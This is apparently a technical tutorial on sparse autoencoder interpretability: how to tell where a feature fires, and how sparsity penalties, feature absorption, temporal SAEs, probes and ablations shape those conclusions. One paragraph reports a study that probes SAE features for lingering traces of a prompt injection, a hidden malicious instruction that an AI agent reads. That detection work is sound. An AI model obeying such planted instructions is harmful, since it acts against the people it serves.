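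The same design works for a beekeeper feature. Suppose every beekeeper prompt is a question with an answer and every goalkeeper prompt is an ordinary sentence. The first two rows below contain all the evidence that such an experiment would produce, with invented maximum activations:

| Prompt | Beekeeper feature | Formatting feature |
|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper, question and answer | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Goalkeeper, ordinary sentence | 0.3 | 0.3 |
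| Beekeeper, ordinary sentence | 6.8 | 0.2 |
| Goalkeeper, question and answer | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Only the last two rows, which separate the subject from the format, distinguish the features. This check matters most for final-token features, because the last token of a prompt is often part of the format, such as the colon after "Answer".

A model may have a concept even if we find only formatting features for it. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote another set of test and ordinary prompts, Gemma 2 9B Instruct's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 0.575 to 0.338. Probes trained on the original prompts still distinguished the rewritten test prompts from the rewritten ordinary ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

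### Reading the tests together

Paraphrase and translation both replace the name while keeping the beekeeper in the sentence. A paraphrase might use "apiarist", and a German translation would be "Der Imker schloss das Tor und ging nach Hause." Each version needs its own naming-span labels because the tokens and their positions may change. "Imker" is a useful test because it looks nothing like "beekeeper", but if the model knows little German, a feature's failure to fire on it is only weak evidence against a concept feature. The table below also covers the implied and password prompts from the exemplar set.

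The reasoning study scored each text only by its maximum activation. Keeping the full traces lets researchers apply the same tests to each firing pattern. The interpretations below are inferences from how the patterns work, and they assume the feature has already passed the checks for position and format.

| Test | Identity-span feature | Final-token feature | Diffuse feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paraphrase:** "apiarist" replaces "beekeeper" | A peak on "apiarist" favors the concept. No peak favors the word. | A peak that stays on the full stop favors the concept. Losing it suggests that the feature depends on the original word. | Continued activation favors the topic. Silence suggests that the original word switches the feature on. |
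| **Translation:** "Imker" replaces "beekeeper" | A peak on "Imker" is strong evidence for the concept. | A peak on the German full stop is strong evidence for the concept, if a German goalkeeper sentence lacks it. | Activation across the German passage favors the topic, if a German passage on another subject lacks it. |
| **Implied concept:** a veil, a smoker and a hive, but no name | Silence is weak evidence for the word, because a feature for named beekeepers would also be silent. | A peak on the full stop suggests that the feature responds to the meaning of the sentence. | Activation that continues after the first clue favors the topic. Spikes on "hive" and "smoker" alone suggest a group of related words. |
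| **Injection:** "beekeeper" appears as a password | A peak on the name fits both explanations. Silence rules out a simple word detector. | A peak on the full stop suggests that any mention is enough. Silence suggests that the sentence has to be about a beekeeper. | Activation through the rest of the text suggests that one mention is enough. Silence suggests that the feature needs the topic. |

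## How the sparse autoencoder shapes the pattern

All of these tests rely on traces, and even a perfectly recorded trace can misrepresent the model. SAE training rewards using few features at each token, which can break a steady signal into scattered spikes or stop a feature from firing on the tokens that name its concept. Some newer SAEs are trained to favor steady activation instead, and at least one of them can make a brief signal look diffuse.

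### How a steady signal can flicker

Suppose a model represents the topic of beekeeping about equally at every token of a passage. A standard SAE could still produce a trace that switches on and off, for the following reasons:

1. At each token, the training loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on active features.
2. A topic feature that stays on for 100 tokens incurs the penalty 100 times. A feature for a single word incurs it once.
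3. Activating a feature lowers the loss at a token only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.
4. If the signal is close to that break-even point, small differences between tokens decide whether the feature fires.

The result is spurious localization. The topic is present throughout, but the feature fires at seemingly arbitrary points.

By the theorem about verbal cues, when the SAE's directions are perpendicular and have length 1, a penalty of size λ shrinks each signal by λ/2 and removes any signal below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature fires only if its signal is above 1. At a signal of 1.20, an activation of zero leaves a squared error of 1.44. An activation of 0.20 leaves a squared error of 1.00 and adds a penalty of 0.40, for a lower total of 1.40, so the feature fires. At a signal of 0.90, an activation of zero leaves a squared error of 0.81, while an activation of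 0.10 gives 0.64 + 0.20 = 0.84, so the feature doesn't fire.

Here is a nearly constant signal over the eligible tokens of "My neighbour Ana is a beekeeper and she left early today.", with the activations that three different penalties would produce:

| | bee | keeper | and | she | left | early | today | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
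| λ = 1 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| λ = 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| λ = 2.2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The scores change with the penalty, although the signal is the same each time:

| | Span share | Final-token share | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.26 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| λ = 1 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| λ = 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
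| λ = 2.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

With the weakest penalty, the trace is as diffuse as the signal. At λ = 2 it fits none of the three patterns, and at λ = 2.2 its span share passes the 0.6 cut-off for identity-span. The activations in the last row add up to only 0.15, so a minimum total for active prompts would probably exclude it, but the row above could easily meet that minimum. If the penalty applied once to all eight tokens together, the loss at λ = 2 would be lowest with an activation of 0.90 at every token.

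Many recent SAEs have no such penalty. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest activations in a batch of tokens, up to an average of k per token, and sets the rest to zero, so a steady feature drops to zero wherever enough other features are stronger. Because the remaining activations keep their full size, the span share changes less than the entropy. With a cutoff of 1, the example would keep only the activations 1.20, 1.10, 1.05 and 1.15, giving a span share of 0.27 and an entropy of 0.67.

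*Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured a similar effect in video by applying an SAE to the image model DINOv2 as it processed the frames of short clips. The average correlation between a feature's values in consecutive frames was 0.435 for the model's own features and 0.277 for the SAE's, a drop of 36%. A feature for a hand pushing an object might fire in frame 3, stop in frame 4 and fire again in frame 6. However, the two averages cover different sets of features, and SAE features could change faster partly because they are more specific.

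For text, Lubana and colleagues restate the sparsity-penalty argument in terms of probability. Minimizing a loss with a sparsity penalty amounts to finding the most probable features under a prior assumption about them. Because the penalties at separate tokens are added together, this prior implies that the features at one token are independent of those at every other. It also implies that the number of features needed stays about the same throughout a text, which doesn't fit their finding that vectors become more complex as a text goes on.

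An experiment on simple stories split the model's activity into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part with equal energy, then compared each with the activations of three standard types of sparse autoencoder (SAE). The similarity was 0.35–0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. Standard SAEs therefore keep some of the slow signal but more of the fast one, which would make features look more localized than the model's activity is.

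### Checking the gaps against the raw projection

An intermittent firing pattern can also accurately reflect the model. Attention lets a model retrieve the topic from an earlier position, so the topic doesn't have to be in the vector at every word. If models reactivate features at function tokens, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the model's own signal would have peaks and gaps. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment showed that steady activity can also come from the model, in the case of dense features.

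The raw projection, p_t = d · x_t, helps to decide between these explanations. Here d is the feature's decoder direction scaled to length 1, and x_t is the model's vector at token t. Sun and colleagues used this projection so that the SAE's threshold would not hide gradual trends.

Luo and colleagues based their measure of persistence on these projections. For a lag of τ tokens, the score is

R(τ) = (average p, τ tokens after firing − average p overall) / (average p at firing − average p overall).

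If a feature's projection averages 2 overall, 10 where the feature fires and 6 five tokens later, R(5) is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A score of 1 means the whole rise has lasted, and 0 means the projection is back to its overall average.

They applied this to two kinds of standard SAE, on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. As a control, they joined sentences from different documents, which keeps each sentence intact but removes their shared topic. The projections faded more slowly in real documents than in the control, so some of the persistence comes from the text beyond the individual sentence.

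To test whether the SAE was leaving out some of this signal, the researchers added each feature's activation from τ tokens earlier, multiplied by a fitted weight, to the SAE's reconstruction of the current token. This reduced the error when the earlier activations came from the same document, but not when they came from shuffled text. At a lag of one token, most of the weights were positive, so the SAE had left out part of the signal in the directions of features that had just fired, as spurious localization predicts. These results are averages over many features, so they can't show whether a particular gap in one trace is spurious.

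For a single feature, a researcher can use the matched prompts as the baseline. Suppose a feature fires on "keeper" and the full stop of "The beekeeper closed the gate and went home." but not on "gate". The researcher subtracts the projections in the goalkeeper sentence from those in the beekeeper sentence, token by token. If the differences are 1.2 at "keeper", 0.9 at "gate" and 1.1 at the full stop, the signal continued through "gate" and the SAE's threshold removed it. If the difference at "gate" is only 0.1, the model's own signal dropped there.

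The projection p_t can also mislead, because it includes contributions from other active features. An SAE has many more features than the vector has dimensions, so their directions overlap. The projection for beekeepers might stay high at "gate" because a feature for farming is active there. Subtracting the goalkeeper sentence's projection removes only what the two sentences have in common.

Recording the encoder's pre-activation along with the projection helps explain gaps in a feature's firing. The projection measures how much of the feature's direction is in the activation vector, and the pre-activation measures how close the feature is to firing. If both are just below their values at active tokens, the threshold is the likely cause of the gap. If the projection is high but the pre-activation is far below zero, the encoder has learned to keep the feature off at that token, possibly because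 another feature fires there instead.

### When a specific feature replaces a general one

Feature absorption occurs when a general feature does not fire on some of its own examples because a more specific feature represents them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it with the first letters of words, because the correct answer is always known. They prompted Gemma 2 2B for a word's first letter and ran Google's Gemma Scope SAEs on the vector at the word.

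In one sparse autoencoder for layer 3, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score for that task is 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires on that word instead.

Feature 1085 also carries the information about the letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for the initial S, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the vector. On "short", ablating feature 1085 affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating what remained no longer had a significant effect.

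Absorption happens because one active feature can incur a smaller sparsity penalty than two. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 at this token. Two separate features would need activations of 1 each, a total of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the single feature gives a lower total loss.

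Chanin and colleagues reproduced this by training an SAE on synthetic data with four true features, one active 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features appear only when the common one was also present. The SAE's feature for the common one now stopped firing whenever the rarer one appeared, and the decoder column for the rarer one included both directions.

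#### What absorption does to a location score

Absorption can be especially misleading about where a feature fires because it may affect the tokens that name an instance. Suppose a feature for occupations would normally fire at 6 on "keeper", 2 on "she" and 2 on the full stop, giving a span share of 0.60 and a final-token share of 0.20. If a more specific beekeeper feature absorbs the activation on "keeper", the span share drops to 0 and the final-token share rises to 0.50. The model's vectors are the same, but the trace now suggests that the model represents the occupation only after the name.

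Testing other occupation names can show whether the feature misses one name or naming spans in general. If the occupation feature fires on "plumber" and "archivist" but does not fire on "beekeeper", the gap is specific to that name. The researcher can then check which feature is active on "beekeeper" instead, and whether that feature's decoder direction contains part of the occupation feature's direction.

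#### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues' detection method uses a linear probe as the reference:

1. Train a probe to recognize the first letter from the model's vectors.
2. Find the SAE features that together track the letter, adding another feature only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
3. List the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which none of those features fires.
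4. For each of these words, estimate how much ablating each active feature would lower the model's score for the right letter.
5. Count the word as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next feature's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. If the probe correctly classifies 400 words that start with S and 20 of them are absorbed, the rate is 5%.

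The researchers chose the cut-offs by inspecting the data, and they consider the rate an underestimate because it misses cases where several features share the absorbed signal or the general feature fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including those trained for the study on small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token, with no clear trend across layers. A beekeeper feature could therefore fail to fire on the name in a wide, sparse SAE but fire on it in a narrower one.

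Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by requiring a small inner group of features to reconstruct the vector on its own. But *Feature Hedging* (2025) found that they are more prone to hedging, in which a narrow SAE mixes correlated features into one. A hedged beekeeper feature might also respond to hives and honey, so its trace could look diffuse in a beekeeping passage that mentions them in different places.

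### SAEs designed for longer spans

Between November 2025 and September 2026, researchers proposed four designs for information that lasts longer than a token. All four rest on an assumption about smoothness, but they build it into different parts of the SAE:

| Design | Training change | Assumption | Trace for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal, November 2025 | Rewards a group of features for being similar on adjacent tokens | Meaning changes little from one token to the next | Yes |
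| Turn-averaged, June 2026 | Reconstructs the average vector of a turn | High-level properties recur across the turn | No |
| Persistent, July 2026 | Carries each feature's activation forward with a learned rate of decay | Each feature fades at a fixed rate of its own | Yes, both with and without the carried activation |
| Chunk-level, September 2026 | Reconstructs or predicts the average vector of 32–512 tokens | Important content recurs within a chunk or in the next one | No |

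#### Smoothness as a training goal

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* reserves 20% of an SAE's features for high-level content. Its contrastive objective makes these features activate more similarly on adjacent tokens of one text than on tokens from different texts. The remaining features reconstruct what the reserved ones leave out.

The paper compares this design with Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs that have the same number of features. For each active feature, it measures the largest change in activation between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the model's vector. Lower values mean smoother traces. In Gemma 2 2B, the reserved features averaged 0.10, compared with 0.15 for the inner group of the Matryoshka SAE. In Pythia 160M, the averages were 0.09 and 0.12.

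The Temporal SAE was hardly any smoother overall, because its other features were rougher. Across all features in Gemma, it scored 0.13, compared with 0.14 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.13 for the BatchTopK SAE. Its reconstruction was about as good, with 75% of the variance explained in Gemma, compared with 75% and 76% for the other two.

Luo and colleagues also trained Temporal SAEs and got mixed results. In Gemma, the reserved features again scored 0.10 and the others 0.15. In Pythia, the reserved features scored higher, at 0.18 compared with 0.11 for the others. The raw projections of the two groups also didn't clearly differ in how long they persisted. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee smooth features.

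Even when the temporal objective does work, the encoder reads only one token's vector at a time, so it can't copy an activation from "keeper" to "gate". The objective favors directions along which the model's vectors change slowly. A diffuse Temporal SAE feature is therefore evidence that some information was present across the passage, but the number of diffuse features in the SAE partly reflects the training objective.

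One of the paper's examples joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. Most of the top features switched on or off at the boundaries between texts, but some kept firing in later, unrelated texts. The encoder had no memory, so either the model's vectors still contained something from the earlier text or the features responded to something the texts had in common.

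#### Activation carried forward

Persistent SAEs do have a memory, because the decoder works from each feature's decaying state instead of its fresh activation. The learned λ that sets the decay can be as high as 0.999. (This λ has nothing to do with the sparsity penalty.)

Luo and colleagues compared their design with standard and Temporal SAEs of the same size. Their design explained 73% of the variance in Gemma and 93% in Pythia, compared with 73% and 94% for the BatchTopK SAE. After training, most features faded quickly. In Gemma, the slowest 1% scored 0.03 on the smoothness measure and the fastest half scored 0.18, compared with 0.14 for all the features of the BatchTopK SAE.

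The researchers calculated these scores from the state, so the low figure for slow features is partly a result of the method. If a feature with λ = 0.99 fires only once, with an activation of 10, its state is 0.10 at that token and still 0.06 fifty tokens later. The token where it fired would account for 2.5% of the total over those 51 tokens, compared with 2.0% for a perfectly even trace. A single spike on "keeper" would therefore look diffuse.

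Location scores should use the fresh activations, which show more usefully where a feature fires. Luo and colleagues sorted the features into five groups by rate of decay and counted the kinds of word on which they fired. Faster features fired on nouns more often than the frequency of nouns would predict, while slower ones tended to fire on punctuation and conjunctions. A slow feature for beekeeping might therefore have a state spread across the passage but fresh activations mainly on commas and full stops.

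The same problem affects a test of whether features retain signs of a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text that an AI agent reads. The researchers trained a probe to detect injections at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Its accuracy fell towards chance with standard SAEs and fast features, but slow features kept a clearer signal. After 350 tokens without any new activation, a state still has 70% of its original value if λ is 0.999, or 3% if λ is 0.99. Luo and colleagues suggest that this carried state and repeated firing both contribute, so the result doesn't show how much of the signal the model itself kept.

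Features that learned slower decay also had raw projections that lasted longer, which suggests that the learned decay rates reflect real differences in how long the model keeps information. The design is useful for ranking features by persistence, even though the SAE's state can't show where in the text the information was.

#### Averages over a turn or a chunk

A turn-averaged SAE takes the average vector of a whole turn as input. Its designers expect topic, style and similar properties to survive the averaging because they affect many tokens, while details of individual words cancel out. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives the example of an assistant that wrongly names 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, while the per-token features were about digits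 and numerical reasoning.

The paper compares both kinds of SAE, trained on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with 32,768 features each. As in the early experiments, a language-model judge rated the turn-averaged descriptions more complete than the per-token ones. When it ranked five lists at once, the turn-averaged descriptions had an average rank of 2.03, compared with 2.36 for the best per-token list (lower is better).

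Some of this advantage may come from the descriptions. The model that wrote them was given whole turns for the turn-averaged features, but texts with individual tokens marked for the per-token features. That could easily have made the descriptions of the turn-averaged features broader than those of the per-token features.

Averaging over a turn removes the information about where in the turn a feature fires. A signal of 10 on one token in a turn of 100, with zero on the rest, has the same average as a signal of 0.1 on every token. Running the SAE trained on averages on single tokens is an unreliable way to recover the pattern, because it reconstructs their vectors poorly. Its squared error was 1.8 times the vectors' average squared length, which is worse than returning zero every time. For an SAE trained on single tokens, the ratio was 0.16.

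The paper also describes a nested version of the SAE, in which half of the features have to reconstruct the average and the full set has to reconstruct each token. Its per-token error was 0.167, close to the ordinary SAE's 0.162, so its traces are usable. A researcher could use this version to check whether features that help describe a whole turn fire throughout it or only at a few points.

The chunk-level SAEs in *Beyond Token Scale* use averages over chunks of ordinary text. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs a chunk's average vector, the Cross-Chunk version predicts a neighboring chunk's average, and the Joint-Chunk version does both. The language model, Qwen3.5 9B, processed the two chunks separately, so neither chunk's vectors contained information from the other. These SAEs and the BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs used for comparison all trained on the same billion tokens.

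The paper sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and counted how many had a consistent meaning that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern couldn't explain. The share was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 17.2% for BatchTopK. In another test, each SAE had to match two passages from the same document that had few words in common. The right passage was among the top five candidates 77.0% of the time with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with the Temporal SAE.

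With cue words such as "wait" removed, a Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the passages in which someone abandons one plan for another, while neither per-token SAE reached 5%. One of those two, the Temporal SAE, did best on the original passages, so the per-token features weren't simply worse at detecting reasoning. When a per-token feature fails a paraphrase test, the model may still represent the concept in a form that the SAE has not isolated.

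A chunk average could preserve a strong signal from a few tokens, so these results don't show that the model's information about reasoning is diffuse. The Cross-Chunk version is also biased against details that appear only once. If a text mentions a beekeeper once, that mention is unlikely to help predict the next chunk, so training does little to make the SAE represent it. The paper reports that Cross-Chunk features were the most likely to fire in both of two adjacent chunks, beyond what chance would produce, but Cross-Chunk training directly encourages this.

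### Repeating the scoring with another SAE and a linear probe

To check whether a pattern comes from the SAE, a researcher can score the same prompts with another SAE for the same model and layer. The second SAE should allow a different number of active features per token, and ideally have a different width too. Changing only the random seed isn't enough, because both SAEs would be under the same pressure to use few features. Chanin and colleagues found that features for a word's first letter tended to miss words starting with that letter in SAEs with few active features, and to fire on the wrong words in SAEs with many. In Gemma 2 2B, the best features came from SAEs with about 25–50 active features per token in the first 13 layers and 50–100 in the last 13.

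The same feature number doesn't refer to the same feature in both SAEs, so the researcher has to find the counterpart. One option is Delisle and Tan's rule, which requires the two features' decoder directions to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The researcher has to choose the counterpart before looking at the traces, because picking the feature with the most similar trace would make the two SAEs agree automatically. If no feature is close enough, the second SAE may split the concept across several features, and the comparison is inconclusive.

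A linear probe avoids the sparsity penalty. None of the Gemma Scope SAE features that Chanin and colleagues tested matched their probes at recognizing first letters, so a probe is a reasonable way to check what an SAE might be missing. For the beekeeper, the probe would learn to separate the vectors at the end of "beekeeper" from those at the end of other occupations. The researcher then applies it to each later token to get one score per position. These scores can be negative, so they can't be used directly to compute a span share. A better summary is an AUROC for each position, which measures how well the probe separates beekeeper prompts from control prompts at "closed", "gate" and the full stop.

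The test prompts need to use templates that the probe hasn't seen. A vector in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, so a probe trained on a few dozen prompts can separate them perfectly by chance. The controls should also cover several occupations, or the probe may learn to recognize "goal" instead of anything about beekeepers.

A probe trained at the name tests whether the same direction remains in use later. If it fails at the full stop, a new probe trained there may still succeed, because the model could store the information in another form. The table assumes that a researcher has tried only the probe trained at the name:

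| First SAE | Second SAE | Probe trained at the name | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity-span | Identity-span | Works only on the name | The model's signal is concentrated on the name |
| Identity-span | Diffuse | Works at every later token | The first SAE's threshold hid the later signal |
| Final-token, silent on the name | Peaks on the name and full stop | Works on the name and full stop | Another feature absorbed the activation on the name |
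| Diffuse, from a persistent state | Identity-span | Works only on the name | The first SAE carried the activation forward |
| Identity-span | Identity-span | Works at every later token | Both SAEs miss the later signal or assign it to other features |

In the last case, two SAEs show the same pattern, but the probe results contradict it. To find the later signal, the researcher can compare the beekeeper and goalkeeper prompts at "gate" and look for other features that become active only when the text mentions a beekeeper. If there are none, the difference may be in the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which the researcher can test with the same probe direction.

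## Testing by intervention which positions matter

Even if two SAEs and a probe locate the beekeeper signal at the same position, the model may use the signal from a different one. A feature might peak on "keeper" while later layers use information about the occupation from the full stop. To test which positions matter, a researcher can ablate the feature at one position at a time and measure how the model's output changes.

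### Four ablations

The test needs a prompt whose continuation depends on the beekeeper, such as "The beekeeper closed the gate and went home. All day he had been looking after his". The output measure is the logit for "bees" minus the logit for "sheep". At each chosen token, the researcher replaces the vector x_t with

x_t − f_t d,

where f_t is the feature's activation at that token and d is its decoder direction. Subtracting from the original vector leaves the SAE's reconstruction error out of the comparison. Swapping in an edited reconstruction would mix that error into the result, unless the baseline run also used a reconstruction.

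After one unaltered run, the researcher ablates the feature on:

- the naming span only
- the final token of the first sentence only
- every token
- as many random tokens as the name has, as a control

As a control, the researcher subtracts from random tokens exactly what the first ablation subtracted from the name. This tests whether the same disturbance would have the same effect elsewhere. Ablating the feature on the random tokens would not test this, because the feature is inactive on most of them and ablating it there would change nothing.

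Here are six possible results, with invented drops in a logit difference that starts at 4.0:

| Name only | Full stop only | All tokens | Random tokens | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.1 | The model uses the feature at the name |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | The model uses the feature at the full stop |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | Both positions contribute separately |
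| 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | Each position can cover for the other, or the feature acts somewhere else |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | The test found no effect |
| 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | The disturbance matters more than its position |

The fourth result is ambiguous because the feature might act at "he", or at "his", where the model makes its prediction. Ablating the feature on the name and the full stop together helps resolve this. A large drop means each position can compensate for the other, while a small drop suggests the feature acts at another token.

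The size of each effect also depends on how much the ablation removes. For the identity-span feature, it removes 17 times as much at "keeper" as at the full stop. The raw effect shows how much the feature contributes at each position, and dividing it by the length of the subtracted vector shows how sensitive the model is at that position.

Raw effect and effect per unit removed can lead to opposite conclusions. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, compared the most rarely active features of a trained SAE with similarly rare features of an untrained one. The trained features had 0.68 times the raw effect but 1.69 times the effect per unit removed.

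A researcher also has to decide where to measure the effect of an ablation. Noël ablated features in Gemma 2 2B and measured the change in the next-token prediction at the same token and three tokens later. The later effect was 38% of the immediate one at layer 5 and 36% at layer 12, but only 8% at layer 19 and 2% at layer 24. Few layers remain above layer 24 to carry a change to other positions. An ablation at the full stop in a late layer could therefore have almost no effect on the choice between "bees" and "sheep", even if it clearly changed the prediction of the word after the full stop.

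### Information that has already moved

Ablation at an early position can fail because the model has already copied the information elsewhere. Suppose attention in layer 8 copies the occupation from "keeper" to the full stop:

1. At layer 5, ablating the feature on "keeper" removes the signal before the model copies it, so the preference for "bees" falls.
2. At layer 12, the same ablation leaves the copy at the full stop intact, so the preference hardly changes.

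The second result means that by layer 12 the model no longer needed this feature at the name, though the name itself may still have mattered. The first result doesn't show that the model reads its answer directly from the name.

A further run can test whether the information reaches the answer through the full stop. The researcher ablates the feature on "keeper" at layer 5, then restores the full stop's original vector at layer 12. If the preference for "bees" returns, the information went through the full stop. If it doesn't, the model must have used another route, such as getting the name directly from "his".

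*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how the important position can change with depth. The study used GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Patching the vector at that name helped restore the right answer throughout the network. The final token became the main site of the prediction only by layers 10 and 11, the last two of twelve. Testing the final token only in an early layer would have missed its later role.

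Copying also limits what researchers can conclude from patching positions one at a time. When Tigges and colleagues patched commas and the words before them separately, each accounted for about half the effect of patching both. In another model, either position might be enough by itself, so patching only one would have no effect.

### Other features that carry the same information

Even at the right position and layer, removing one feature may leave enough information in the others for the model to still answer correctly. Munigety trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on the final token at layer 9, using 2,000 prompts of the same kind that drew on 16 names. Each name had at least one feature whose mean activation was 30–52 when that name was the right answer and 0–7 when it was the giver's name.

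These features depend on a name's role as well as its identity. "Mary" appears in both cases, but the feature responds strongly only when Mary is receiving something, and it does so at the final token, after the sentence has made the roles clear.

Munigety then ablated the ten most selective features one at a time. On prompts where the feature's name was the answer, the logit difference between the two names fell by an average of 0.67 from a baseline of 3.77. On other prompts, it hardly changed. Each feature therefore has a specific effect, but ablating it leaves most of the preference for the right name in place.

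Removing more features at once had little further effect:

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety takes this as evidence of redundant pathways, but the experiment barely tests for them. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names. If all 16 names are equally common, removing those features affects the right answer in only ten of every 16 prompts. The expected average drop is 0.67 × 10/16, or 0.42, close to the observed 0.39. Removing Tom's feature doesn't test how the model predicts Mary, so a better test would remove all the features that support Mary.

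There is other evidence that more than one component is involved. A head in layer 10, after the ablation at layer 9, helps bring the right name to the final token. Another head in layer 10 has a negative effect on the right name. Munigety calls it a backup head, but a negative effect is not itself evidence of backup. The head could still mask the effect of an ablation if its negative effect shrank once the name's signal had weakened.

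Redundancy may also come from features with nearly identical decoder directions. Noël warns that removing one of them can leave the concept partly represented. In the Gemma Scope SAE that the study tested, however, features with closer neighbors tended to have larger effects (rank correlation 0.22). Masking alone would make their effects smaller, so near-duplicates are worth checking for but don't automatically explain a small effect.

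#### Strong firing and strong effects

A high activation doesn't guarantee a large effect. The feature for Sid was 321 times as active when Sid was the answer as when he was the giver, but ablating it lowered the logit difference by only 0.34. For Jane's feature, the ratio was 19 and the drop was 1.16. Across ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. Selectivity is therefore a poor guide to importance, but ten features are too few to conclude that highly selective features matter less, since chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time.

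The effects also changed with the wording. Munigety rewrote the prompts in the form "After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to". The features still fired strongly, with mean activations of 27–44, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. The 0.89 comes from a different set of measurements than the earlier 0.67, and some features varied much more than these averages did. Ablating Sid's feature had an effect of 0.34 in one test with the original wording and 0.85 in another.

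A beekeeper feature could therefore have the same trace in two templates but contribute much more to the answer in one. Repeating the ablations in every template would reveal this. These experiments can't show whether the name-role features matter anywhere else in the sentence, because the SAE was trained, read and ablated only at the final token.

### When the autoencoder chooses the position

Many studies ablate a feature at the token where it fires most strongly, so the SAE under test determines the test position. If an identity-span feature peaks on names and a final-token feature peaks on full stops, this method tests each feature only where it already looks important.

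Noël measured how much this choice affects comparisons between SAEs. The experiment used six SAEs trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and six trained on the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. Within each set, the SAEs started from the same initial values so that a given feature number would refer to the same feature in all six. They differed in one training choice each, such as the learning rate, the number of active features, the order of the text or how freely the decoder could change.

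Different SAEs rarely gave the same token for testing a feature. With 384 text sequences, any two SAEs gave the same token for 13.9% of features in Gemma 2 and 11.3% in Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, random choices among the tokens where each feature fired would have matched 3.5% of the time. The tokens from two SAEs were typically 118 positions apart in that model, compared with 137 for random choices.

More text made the disagreement worse, because it offered more possible peaks:

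| Text sequences | Same token, Gemma 2 2B | Same token, Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 18.1% | 13.6% |
| 384 | 13.9% | 11.3% |
| 1,536 | 10.0% | 9.4% |

The small training runs don't explain all of this disagreement. Noël also compared six published Gemma Scope SAEs, matching their features by decoder direction. The SAEs selected the same token for 30–48% of matched features, depending on the pair. Even among matched features with a cosine similarity above 0.9, the figure was only 52–60% in the two pairs examined this way.

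#### Three rules for choosing tokens

The next question was how much of the apparent disagreement about a feature's effect comes from testing it at different tokens. Noël compared three rules:

- **Own peaks:** each SAE uses up to six tokens where its own version of the feature is strongest.
- **Shared tokens:** all six SAEs use the same tokens, chosen by ranking each token by the weakest of the six activations.
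- **Shared tokens from all peaks:** the candidates are the strongest tokens for any SAE, provided that the feature fires there in all six. The rule ranks them by average activation.

The main measure is the feature-by-SAE interaction, the part of the variance that comes from features changing their relative scores between SAEs. Suppose one SAE gives two features scores of 5 and 2. If another gives them 6 and 3, the difference between the scores is still 3, so there is no interaction. If it gives them 2 and 5, the interaction is large.

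| Rule | Interaction, Gemma 2 2B | Interaction, Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Own peaks | 7.6% | 11.9% |
| Shared tokens | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Shared tokens from all peaks | 0.0% | 6.3% |

Under the first shared rule, using the same tokens removes most of the disagreement. The zeros mean that the method couldn't detect an interaction, though one may still exist. The third rule matters because ranking by the weakest activation favors tokens on which the SAEs already agree. The third rule still removed the detectable interaction in Gemma 2, but only about half of it in Gemma 3. It also left fewer features to compare, 64 and 36 instead of 93 and 53, so its estimates are less precise.

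Noël also calculated how well one set of SAEs would predict the scores from another:

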